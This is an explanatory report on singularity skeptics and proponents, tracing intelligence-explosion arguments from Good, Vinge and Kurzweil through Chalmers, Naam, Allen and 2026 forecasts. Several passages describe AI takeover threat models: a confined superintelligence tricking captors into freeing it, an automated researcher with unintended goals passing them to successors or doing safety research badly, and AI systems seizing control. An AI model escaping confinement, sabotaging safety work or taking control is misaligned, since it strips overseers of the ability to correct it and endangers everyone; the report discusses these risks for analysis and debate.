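# Technologists who doubt the singularity but worry about advanced AI

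## What the singularity claim says and what its doubters deny

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence changes the world so fast that earlier ways of forecasting fail. People who expect one usually expect it to come through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI designs a better one at an accelerating rate. Many engineers, computer scientists and technology writers doubt that this will happen, but some of them still think advanced AI could do lasting harm or change society deeply. The singularity claim combines several propositions, and these views can look inconsistent mostly because people on both sides treat it as one.

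The novelist Ramez Naam met this confusion from both directions in 2014. His fiction features neural implants, brain-to-brain communication and uploaded minds, and he taught at a place called Singularity University, so people took him for a believer, as Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, remarks. (The novelist Charlie Stross had the same trouble: *Stross on Singularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes him complaining of readers who finish one of his novels and take him for a zealot.) Then an article in *Popular Science* called Naam a "Singularity skeptic". The futurist George Dvorsky found the label surprising and proposed a debate, which the website io9 ran as Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*

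Naam's position there fits neither label well. He is certain that smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle, but thinks they are far harder to build than enthusiasts suppose. He dislikes the word "singularity", which in mathematics means a division by zero, where a value leaps to infinity, and he sees no reason why a mind twice as clever as a human could make itself infinitely clever. He also thinks the laws of nature generally work against runaway self-improvement, since on many hard problems exponentially more computing power yields only steady progress. Yet he worries about software and technology running out of control, and about an arms race in autonomous weapons. He sees an edge for the first country to let its drones fight by themselves, because enemies can jam a drone's radio link and human pilots react slowly.

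Dvorsky is nominally the believer, but he is "on the fence" about a runaway. He fears a growing population of narrow but very powerful systems that act at speeds and scales people cannot follow, and he would happily retire the word "singularity" too. By the end, the two disagree mainly about defence. Naam expects the technology that creates a danger to supply the protection as well, as spam filters did for spam, while Dvorsky expects a superintelligence to hack the filters. Naam calls himself "wildly optimistic" about the future, which makes him one of the more optimistic people who reject a singularity and still worry.

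### Three ideas under one word

The oldest of these ideas is the self-improving machine, which the statistician I. J. Good set out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The explosion takes up only a few sentences of the paper, which is mostly about how brains might store meaning and memory. It follows from Good's definition that the machine can design a better one, but not that the better machine will find the next improvement as easy or easier. Good gives no argument for that second claim beyond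 the word "unquestionably".

Good was hopeful about the prospect. He opened by writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine, and he wrongly thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. In a passage that later writers often quote, he said the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

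Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, drew a different conclusion from Good's argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed. He based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and AI was only one of the routes he considered. Computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain.

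Vinge argued by analogy that superhuman minds would bring a break with the past. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would stand to humans roughly as humans stand to animals. Vinge concluded that people living before the change could not say what would follow "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled John von Neumann speaking in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, but Vinge took him to mean ordinary progress going ever faster, and considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity.

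Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, uses the term in a sense closer to von Neumann's. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of each stage to build the next, so its pace grows exponentially. His best evidence is a plot of 49 calculating machines across the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. When one way of building computers reaches its limits, another replaces it; the integrated circuit was the fifth such method.

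From there he generalises to technology as a whole, assuming that its rate of progress doubles every decade. A century of progress at the 2001 rate would then take only 25 years, if each decade is counted at the speed reached by its end. Ten years at double speed produce 20 years' worth of progress, ten at four times the speed produce 40, and five at eight times produce another 40. Continued to 2100, the same method gives about 20,000 years of progress in one century. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumed doubling is doubtful because no one can measure the rate of progress of all technology the way one can measure calculations per second per dollar.

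Futurism quotes Kurzweil as predicting that a machine will pass a valid Turing test (a test of whether it can pass for human in conversation) in 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045, the date people associate with him. According to AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, he extrapolates computing capacity to the 2040s, when the capacity produced each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today, and he considers that profound enough to count as the singularity. He doesn't count the early 2030s, although he expects machines to have passed the brain by then. The 2045 date therefore marks when computing capacity reaches a level he chose as large enough, and it doesn't require any particular event that year.

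Someone can accept one of these ideas and reject another. Yudkowsky (2007), an advocate of the intelligence explosion whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported, sorted singularity talk into three schools: accelerating change, which he credits to Kurzweil; the event horizon, Vinge's limit on prediction; and the intelligence explosion, Good's and his own. The mild forms support one another, but the strong forms conflict. Anyone who extends today's computing trends smoothly to 2099 is predicting what follows an event that Vinge thought no one could see past. They are also assuming that progress will keep to its old curve after machines much faster than people take over the research. Kurzweil rejects Vinge's limit. He thinks people can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life after the singularity, and he adds that growth rates stay finite throughout,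 however vertical the curve looks beforehand. Naam accepts exponential progress in computing and expects it in solar power, but he rejects the runaway.

People who expect a singularity also differ in what they fear or hope it will bring. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes and did not think it the most frightening one. Kurzweil expects civilization to remain human, with people merging with their technology. Since people can believe in a singularity without dreading it, it would be odd if doubters had to be calm about advanced AI.

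### The argument in five steps

The version that matters most in current debate is Good's, with a lower starting point. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe a chain of events by which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole. Spelled out, the chain has these links:

1. People can build human-level AI.
2. Such AI can do AI research.
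3. Each improvement makes the next one easier or faster to reach.
4. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, therefore arrives within a short time.
5. Its arrival decides humanity's future.

Much confusion comes from treating the second and third links as one. Recursive self-improvement means only that AI systems do the research that produces their successors. It may speed up, hold steady or fade out, and it amounts to an intelligence explosion only if it speeds up. Yudkowsky compares the explosive case to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement leads to 0.9 more, one initial advance yields ten in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the process dies away, even though machines did all the work. If each leads to 1.1 more, every round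 is larger than the last, and growth continues until something outside the process stops it.

The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called takeoff. A fast takeoff takes months or less, and a slow one takes years or decades. "Hard takeoff", Naam's phrase, means much the same as a fast one. A process can feed on itself and still accelerate slowly. In the example with 1.1, if each round needs a year of experiments and construction, the pace takes about seven years to double. It also matters which activities the machines take over. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that runs on software improvements alone from slower kinds that also need better chip designs or new chip factories. A person could well expect one of the slower kinds but not the software one.

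### Where the doubters get off

Some doubters, such as Roger Penrose and John Searle, argued that thinking machines were impractical. Vinge called their arguments widely respected and conceded that if they were right, there might never be a singularity. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson distinguishes himself from both men by saying that he doesn't pretend to know.

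Another group has no objection in principle to human-level AI but expects progress to stall before reaching it. In Vinge's description of this outcome, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further gains required. The world would be left with very powerful computers in which nothing ever "woke up". He thought people might remember the period as a golden age, and also as the end of progress. The doubt had some basis, because little was known about how much computing power would match a brain. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop put hardware equal to the brain ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the machines of the day could have fallen short by a factor of ten billion.

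Fewer people have contested the step from human-level AI to AI research, probably because Good's definition leaves little room for doubt. A machine that can do everything a clever person can do can also design machines. But real systems may be uneven, for example strong at writing code but weak at judging which experiments to fund. Someone who expects AI to stay uneven expects the loop to keep needing human researchers and to run at roughly their speed.

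Naam mainly objects to the next step in the argument. He accepts that a smarter machine could be built but denies that its intelligence would make the next improvement easier, a point he also tried to quantify in 2014. Others accept that self-improvement could accelerate but dispute the timetable, because experiments, factories and institutions take time however clever the researcher is. Both groups can expect superintelligence eventually while denying that it will come through an intelligence explosion, or that it will come suddenly.

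A person can even accept superintelligence without concluding that its arrival settles everything. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming and that they threatened the human status quo. But he thought people could constrain them with rules or physical confinement, inspect their results and use those safely. Vinge thought this was hopeless. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over what felt to them like years, the prisoners would surely think of "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

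Doubts about when a singularity would happen are separate from doubts about whether it would. In his title, Naam describes the singularity as further off than it appears, and Hertling (2014) also focused on timing in his reply, *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*. But an intelligence explosion could still happen as late as 2200, and human-level AI could arrive next year without leading to one. Hertling's more useful suggestion is to treat the question like the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable alien civilizations by multiplying a string of uncertain factors. Someone who gives 80 percent to each of the four links up to and including a quick superintelligence, assuming in each case that the earlier ones hold, gives all four together only about 41 percent. A skeptic therefore doesn't need one decisive objection, although most skeptics who write about the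 subject have one.

A singularity skeptic is someone who thinks an intelligence explosion unlikely, whether or not they expect human-level AI. This report covers a narrower group, who doubt that each improvement makes the next easier, or that superintelligence would follow quickly, but still take the long-term effects of AI seriously. Someone who denies that machines can think rejects the argument at an earlier step and needs neither doubt. Someone who expects AI to stall soon may worry about existing systems but has little reason to worry about much stronger ones. Doubting the explosion also doesn't justify dismissing the subject, as Yudkowsky complained readers do when they hear that some "crazy nerds" have a religion about computers. Dvorsky accused the *Popular Science* article of a similar dismissal. Naam, whom the article had presented as a skeptic, spent much of the debate on malware,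 autonomous drones and insecure household devices.

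## The case that self-improving AI would run away

Forty-five years after Good's paper, the philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the argument it had left out. In *The Singularity* (2010), he regretted that academics had mostly ignored the idea. He wrote the argument out as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can see which premise they have to deny.

### Chalmers's three premises

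Chalmers calls a system "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He judges intelligence purely by behaviour, which sets aside Searle's worry about whether a machine really understands anything. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
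2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these periods to be cautious, and he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban on the research would count as a defeater, but a flaw in the reasoning about self-improvement would not, so the exception doesn't make the argument trivially true.

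He gave two reasons for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, and people will in time be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. He admitted that every path to AI had proved surprisingly hard. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

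The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since improving the process doesn't produce smarter children. Brain simulation has the same problem, because beyond a certain point, making the simulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so this premise is easier to accept now than it was in 2010.

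The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some margin. If the extra intelligence lets it design a system better, by at least the same margin, than any its creator could design, then that system can do the same, and enough such steps lead to AI++. Chalmers calls the underlying assumption the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks this thesis is the most promising target for opponents. A 10 percent gain might yield only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21 percent above where it began, no matter how many generations followed.

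But the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. Chalmers suggests a hundred as an example. He answers people who deny that intelligence is a single measurable thing by saying that the argument works with any ability machines can use to improve that same ability, such as programming, provided that other abilities people care about rise with it. An intelligence explosion could therefore be uneven, with machines improving much more in science than in wisdom. People make a similar argument today, with AI research as the ability that improves itself.

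### Why the process might be fast

Chalmers separately assumes that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than brains do, since the three premises don't imply that the process will be quick. He quotes an early, extreme version of this idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who supposed in 1996 that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, measured in the worker's subjective time. Once machines as capable as humans do the work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the machines now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The doubling times add up to four years, by which point speed would be infinite. Physics rules out infinite speed, and Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete. Chalmers replies that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so a process that stopped at those limits could still go very far.

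Yudkowsky's later argument doesn't depend on computers continuing to get faster. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. He calculated that a human mind running a million times faster would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these arguments to a wide audience, gave as much weight to the ease of copying software as to its speed. A human expert takes decades to raise and train, and the next expert has to start from nothing. Copying a trained program takes only as long as transferring the file, and what one copy learns can go to all the others. The number of copies that can run at once depends on the supply of chips, but a company that has just trained a powerful model already owns many of them.

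Bostrom also gave a rough formula for the pace: the rate of improvement equals the design effort applied divided by the difficulty of the problem. While people do the designing, effort grows slowly. Once the system does most of the designing itself, effort grows with its ability, and progress accelerates unless the problem gets harder at least as fast. Muehlhauser and Salamon report that Yudkowsky defines intelligence as the power to steer toward goals divided by the resources used. On that definition, a program that gets more out of the same chips has become more intelligent, so an explosion could begin in software before anyone builds a new chip factory.

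### Automating AI research first

The version of the argument debated in 2026 starts with a narrower machine than Good's, one that only has to do AI research, which is mostly work at a computer. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, an influential earlier statement from Situational Awareness, imagines a leading laboratory going from a few hundred researchers to more than 100,000 times as many, all of them automated and working day and night. The essay assumes that better algorithms alone make AI about ten times more efficient every two years, which is a 100,000-fold gain over a decade. It expects the automated researchers to achieve that gain in a year or less. Progress would then be about ten times faster with 100,000 times the researchers, which leaves room for an enormous amount of duplicated and wasted effort.

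The best-known story built on this idea is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) presented as their best guess about how superhuman AI might arrive. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The story has two endings, one in which the developers race and one in which they slow down.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the mechanism these scenarios share. In them, AI first becomes good enough at coding and research to automate its own development. Within a few months it produces training data and practice tasks for its successors, and finds an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do. The successors then pick up law, medicine and other fields quickly, with only a little human data to confirm that the method works. Less than a year after AI took over its own improvement, it can transform the world.

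The efficient learning algorithm is the step that most needs defending, because current systems need vastly more examples than people do. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that such an algorithm must be possible because people already have one. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of what the self-driving company Waymo needed to train its cars. He also expects that a system able to master many kinds of digital work will have learned how to learn, so it won't have to start from scratch in each new field. The human example shows that learning from little data is possible, but not how long automated researchers would take to discover how to do it.

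Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, used to be one of the doubters. Transformer quotes him as expecting that models would need enormous amounts of expert demonstration in every field. He changed his mind in autumn 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AIs as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months. He expects AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

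Progress in mathematics persuaded Patel most. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2025 one could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which Patel says took 88 hours. He attributes this progress to the fact that a computer can check answers in mathematics, so developers can give a model thousands of rounds of practice and reward it when it is right. He thinks the same is true of AI research, because developers can test whether a new training method produces a better model for the money.

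An obvious objection is that the machines prove things without understanding which are worth proving. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel accepts the point about mathematics but thinks it matters much less for AI. Mathematicians want to understand, and a new theory helps them do that far more than a long list of settled conjectures, whereas AI companies want methods that work and have made fifteen years of progress without much new theory. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which appeared in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, since many of them already knew about attention, its central component. Patel thinks persistence and a wide knowledge of related work would lead to many more improvements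 of that kind.

I think this is the strongest form of the case at the moment, but the comparison is weaker when it comes to the resources needed to check a result. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but a laboratory may have to train a very large model to find out whether a training method still works at that scale.

Patel also estimates that an automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human one. In a passage that the blog Noahpinion quotes, he says that today's AIs work at about ten times human speed, and that automated researchers would also work nights and weekends. A week has 168 hours, which is 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so at ten times human speed the figure would be 42. It would be about 50 if the human did 34 hours of real work a week, and 28 if the human worked 60.

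The estimate assumes that the machines are already as good as the best human researchers, that the tenfold speed of AIs on the tasks they do now carries over to the whole job, and that the machines never sit idle waiting for a result. The figure of 50 measures labour, and turning it into a rate of progress takes a further argument. Suppose a ten-week project consists of five weeks of work and five weeks of waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up. Doing the work 50 times faster cuts the project to 5.1 weeks, so it finishes about twice as fast. Automated researchers could run other projects while they wait, but only with enough chips for all the experiments.

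In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he has spent a year and a half arguing that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He claims that AI research can be automated despite those gaps, and that the automated researchers would then help to close them. His case doesn't depend on how useful AI is in ordinary offices.

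### The forecasts of November 2026

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published new forecasts the same week as Patel's essay. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, arrives roughly when a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. All the forecasters think this will probably happen during 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

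The largest influence on the forecasts by Lifland and colleagues was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They infer from this that AI has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7, which would put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They use several methods to forecast when the automated researcher will arrive. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending what staff report about their own productivity gives the middle of 2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure, and a later date if the runs must also match a slower pace in May.

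These methods agree fairly well, but they don't independently confirm one another, because several use the same estimate or other data from the same company. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was under 4 percent even in the group's most aggressive model. Lifland and colleagues mostly ask what was wrong with the model, but such a surprising result is also some reason to doubt the estimate, for which METR itself gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

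The group's dates have also moved in both directions. When *AI 2027* appeared, the group considered 2027 the most likely year, though its members' median dates were somewhat later. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of a *Guardian* article, by January 2026 they expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. They have since moved back to 2027. The blogger thezvi, who shares most of their worries, puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half and thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report.

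Paul Christiano's change of tone drew as much attention, because for years he was the best-known advocate of a slower takeoff among people who worry about AI. In 2018 he argued that the world economy would probably double in four years before it ever doubled in one. That is slow only compared with an explosion lasting days or weeks, but it would give people a few years of obvious warning. Christiano helped invent a standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, led safety work at the US government's AI institute, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks here for himself.

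Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He sees a meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months, although much of the risk comes later. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real figure is much lower, and says that it can't be derived from a model or a record of similar cases.

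In his other forecast, about AI's capabilities, he gives a "reasonable chance" that within a year developers will produce systems much better than humans at almost everything (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises this as a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. This is not the probability of a takeover, because a system could have that power and never use it.

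Some skeptics now differ from these forecasters less than their reputations suggest. Later in November, Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who doesn't expect full automation until about 2040. Kokotajlo saw a more than 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil put the chance at around 20 percent (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

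### Less time and larger leads

Proponents care about speed mainly because they expect developers to make mistakes. A developer who finds a fault in one model can normally fix it before building the next. If each model helps build its successor and the successor arrives sooner, the developer has less time to find faults. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, makes this point about the checks a company runs before letting a new model work on its successor. A model with goals its developers didn't intend could pass them on to its successor or do the safety research badly, and people who no longer followed the work would have trouble noticing. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to give an automated researcher the right goals, and that using it to improve AI further would leave everyone in a very bad position.

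Stopping halfway could be hard too. Christiano expects that if a company built a very powerful system and wanted to hold it back, someone might steal the system or the methods for making it. Rivals would then press on, and the company would have to continue too. He also doubts that companies' risk assessments are mature enough to show when things are starting to go wrong. These worries are why he and the AI Futures Project call for slowing down before the process begins.

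Speed could also turn a small lead into a very large one. Suppose two developers are six months apart, and the leader's progress becomes ten times faster. By the time the second developer reaches the point where the leader sped up, the leader has made five years' worth of progress at the old rate. Bostrom called a lead large enough to allow complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage", and thought a fast takeoff made it more likely that a single project would gain one. A company or government that kept full control of its AI could use this advantage against everyone else, so the danger exists even if the machine doesn't have bad goals. If another developer stole the system, the lead would shrink, but that developer would have even less time to check it.

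## The objection that each improvement is harder than the last

These dangers all depend on progress speeding up once machines take over the research. Many people who have built computers and software doubt it would speed up, because in their experience the easy gains come first and each later one takes more work.

IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, collected several versions of this doubt in a June 2008 special report on the singularity. Its editor, Glenn Zorpette, dismissed the hope that people alive today would upload their minds and live forever, which he associated mainly with Kurzweil. But he also complained in his introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, that the debate was "too rarely a real argument". He commissioned articles mostly from people who had not publicly taken a side.

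The magazine also put questions to ten scientists and technologists. Only three expected a singularity within 70 years, according to *The Singularity: An IEEE Spectrum Special Report*, a blog post of May 2008. Their answers in the special report have little in common. The psychologist Steven Pinker said that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely, and recalled the domed cities and jet packs imagined in his childhood. Gordon Bell, who had helped design many of Digital Equipment Corporation's minicomputers, basically supported the idea but had trouble seeing the specific transitions that would let exponential growth continue from one technology to the next. Douglas Hofstadter, who studies computer models of thought, doubted that a singularity would come in the next couple of centuries, but thought the consequences would be enormous because humans would no longer be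 the highest form of sentient life on the planet.

The magazine published another piece on the subject nine years later, *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017). Crowder (2017) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one expert expected computers to match human brains by 2029, while another thought it would take "maybe many hundred years".

### Moore and Hawkins

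Gordon Moore, who cofounded the chipmaker Intel, was the most striking skeptic in the 2008 group because singularity enthusiasts cite Moore's law more than any other trend. The law describes the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Moore told the magazine that he didn't expect a singularity, "at least for a long time", and added, "I don't know why I feel that way." He then argued that human development involves much more than intellect. People can manipulate their fingers and other body parts, and he didn't see how machines would close that overall gap, even if they surpassed humans intellectually.

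Moore's doubt is more about machines' physical abilities than about runaway research. He accepts that machines might outthink people. An automated AI researcher would work mostly at a computer, so poor dexterity wouldn't stop it from improving software, though it would matter if the next improvement required a new chip factory.

At an Intel event the year before, Moore said of his own law that exponential growth in any physical thing comes to an end (Fortune, *Live Moira Gunn interviews Gordon Moore at Intel Developer Forum*, 2007). For chips, he said, the speed of light and the size of atoms would set the limits. He was amazed that the industry had kept getting around earlier obstacles, but he expected it to hit a real limit in another ten to fifteen years.

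Jeff Hawkins told the magazine that the singularity "will never happen". He had founded Palm Computing, which made early handheld computers, and then Numenta, which models its software on the human neocortex. He took the singularity to mean intelligent machines designing further intelligent machines, with intelligence increasing exponentially over a short period. Intelligence depends largely on experience and training, he argued, so a better algorithm or a bigger brain isn't enough. He also thought exponential growth consumes matter, energy and time exponentially, and saw no reason why intelligent machines would be an exception.

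Hawkins told the magazine that people would build machines more intelligent than humans, and that this might happen quickly, but he still expected "no runaway growth in intelligence". By December 2014 he expected, far too optimistically, to need less than five years to finish working out how the neocortex functions, according to *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014).

He is partly right about training. Developers must train each new model, which takes time and many chips. But they can then copy the trained model, as Bostrom stressed, so the delay comes once per generation rather than once per machine.

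The point about resources is harder to judge. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, a student essay on a Stanford website, connects it with the physicist Theodore Modis, who argued that growth which looks exponential usually turns out to follow an S-curve, starting fast, then slowing and flattening as it nears a ceiling. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who extends an exponential curve for a century, but it is little help in predicting the next few years unless one knows how high the ceiling is. Suppose machine intelligence follows a logistic S-curve from human level toward a ceiling a thousand times higher. When it reaches a hundred times human level, its percentage growth rate will still be about 90 percent of what it was at the start. Chalmers's reply about brains and physical limits applies here too, since an explosion that eventually stops could still go very far.

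In the same issue, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to the habit of extrapolating exponential growth to its logical conclusion. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he called the resulting story dramatic, simple and wrong. Vinge, writing last in the issue, conceded that using trends for outright forecasts was "asking for embarrassment" and claimed only that they raised the possibility of a singularity. He added that programmers would have to find ways to exploit the hardware trend.

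### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a cofounder of Microsoft who later funded a large brain science institute, thought programmers would not manage this soon. He and the computer scientist Mark Greaves explained why in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They thought a singularity might happen one day, but denied that it would come by 2045, as Kurzweil had predicted.

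Allen and Greaves argued that faster hardware alone would not produce human-level AI, because the programs of 2011 would have made the same mistakes however fast they ran. Human-level AI would require new software, which they thought nobody could write without first understanding how human cognition works.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) divides the rest of the argument into three possible routes to the software. Scientists could come to understand the brain in detail, but Allen and Greaves thought this work had barely begun. Engineers could try to duplicate a brain by scanning it, but a scan shows how the parts connect without showing how each part behaves. Programmers could build something equivalent from scratch, but AI research seemed far from this and didn't appear to be improving exponentially.

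Allen and Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" would slow all three routes. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they tend to find that each new level of detail is more complicated than the last, so they need more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories. Discoveries also come irregularly. One of their examples is neuroplasticity, the brain's capacity to reorganise itself. No one could have predicted when it would be discovered by extrapolating from a trend. They thought such breakthroughs might come by 2045, but that the law of accelerating returns gave no reason to expect it.

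That law was much more ambitious than Moore's, because Kurzweil applied it to technology as a whole. Allen and Greaves replied that it describes past progress and isn't a law of physics, so it may not continue to hold.

Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that month, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He agreed that hardware wasn't enough, but denied that software had stood still. His best evidence came from a report by the US president's science advisers, which described a production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about a minute by 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution roughly 1,000 times and better algorithms roughly 43,000 times, so the algorithms doubled in efficiency about once a year for fifteen years. That is an impressive gain on a task where anybody can see whether a program has become faster,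 but it is much weaker evidence about how quickly software was approaching human intelligence.

He also thought Allen and Greaves had exaggerated the complexity of the brain. By his estimate, the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, of which perhaps half concerns the brain. That is too little information to specify trillions of connections one by one, so he reasoned that the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns, and that scientists need only understand those patterns. But even instructions this short could be hard to work out, and a genome produces a brain only with the help of a developing body and years of experience.

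AI Impacts thought the dispute was still open in 2015. Allen and Greaves gave no comparable measures of progress in brain science or AI, and slow progress toward a distant goal doesn't imply that nobody will reach it by a particular date.

### Building without understanding

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have since undercut one premise of the article, that capable software can't be built without a theory of cognition. Developers train one by having a network predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and adjusting its internal numbers whenever it predicts badly. They did not need a detailed theory of the brain for this, and they still cannot fully explain how the finished network produces its answers. In effect, they built software from scratch, an approach Allen and Greaves had thought unpromising, and the network learned much of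 what the programmers didn't know how to write.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had allowed for a similar obstacle in his article for the 2008 issue. He listed four abilities that any human-level AI would need, including the language of a four-year-old and the manual dexterity of a six-year-old. He thought they might take ten years or a hundred, because they would require fundamental breakthroughs, and perhaps a new conceptual framework, as well as faster computers. Language models have since gone far beyond the language of a four-year-old, although no one first developed a theory of how children acquire it.

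Even if developers don't need to understand what they build, the brake could still slow progress if each gain takes more experiments, data and computing power than the last. Allen and Greaves offered no evidence on whether it does, because they expected a lack of understanding to stop progress earlier.

Their premise would also have been reassuring, because if nobody could build human-level AI without understanding cognition, whoever built such a system would understand it fairly well. Developers can now build very capable systems that they can't explain, so someone who rejects the singularity for much the same reasons as Allen may have more cause to worry about AI than he did.

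### Naam's calculation

Naam tried to quantify the objection in 2014. He started with computational chemistry, in which scientists simulate molecules. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when the field began in the 1950s, but the simulations are still hard because the computation required grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, it grows with the square of the size, so a molecule twice as large takes four times the computation.

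Suppose designing minds is like this, a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of effort to design, and a designer supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence. If a human team of level 1 has somehow built an AI of level 2, the AI can supply 2 units of effort, enough to design a mind of level √2, or about 1.41. That is about 70 percent of the AI's level, and Naam concluded that this is "not escape velocity".

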